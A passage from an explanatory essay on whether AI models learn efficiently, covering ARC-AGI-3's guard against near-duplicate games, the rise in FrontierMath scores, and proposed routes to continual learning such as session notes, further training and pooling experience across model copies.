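Developers could also have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation made this harder by rejecting games that were too much alike, which it tested by checking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Memorised solutions would help little in such varied games, but general habits of exploring and testing guesses could carry over. If they did, broad training would have produced the efficient learning, which would weaken Chollet's contrast between the two. However, a person doesn't need thousands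 of practice games to acquire those habits.

Results in mathematics depend more clearly on broad training. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected and reduced the set in the meantime, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but those changes can't account for such a large improvement. Mathematics has a huge written record and answers that a computer can check, so it is ideal for the training that developers already do. Models can therefore reach expert level in such a field without learning efficiently, but their scores are little evidence about how they would do in fields that lack those advantages.

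### Continual learning

A person who finishes an ARC-AGI-3 game will play it better next week, but a model normally won't, because playing doesn't change its parameters. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after the initial training, would remove this limitation. The biologist would also need it in an AI assistant, which would have to retain her corrections and apply them to next month's slides.

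Developers can imitate it by having a model keep notes and read them at the start of each session. This may help a lot. OpenAI's features for managing what GPT-6 Astra kept in view during a game raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, with no change to the model itself. But the foundation designed each game to take a person about 20 minutes at most, whereas learning a job takes months. The notes for a job would become very long, and people often can't write down what they have learned.

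Another option is to train the model further on its experience. New training can overwrite older skills, so developers usually mix in earlier material, much as Norman and colleagues did when they trained a model on a child's recordings in a single pass. The model must also learn efficiently. If changing its behaviour takes thousands of examples, a few corrections from a colleague will have little effect.

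Forethought expects learning within a session to improve greatly once AI systems do most of the research. Models already learn much more efficiently from a prompt than from training. Forethought thinks they could go further if they stored a list of their own internal representations, something like thoughts, instead of a list of words. It considers this a likely route but doesn't claim that it already works.

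Patel describes a different arrangement, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Copies of a model would take different jobs and send what they learned to a central model, which would combine it in batches. Human workers can't pool experience this way, so an AI system with human-level continual learning could soon know far more about work than any person.

Patel doesn't expect the first company that manages this to get far ahead of its rivals. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything new, and rivals would soon work out how the system operated. He expects progress to resemble that of in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers are still improving. In December 2025, he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning during 2026, but that reaching the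 human level could take another 5 to 10 years.
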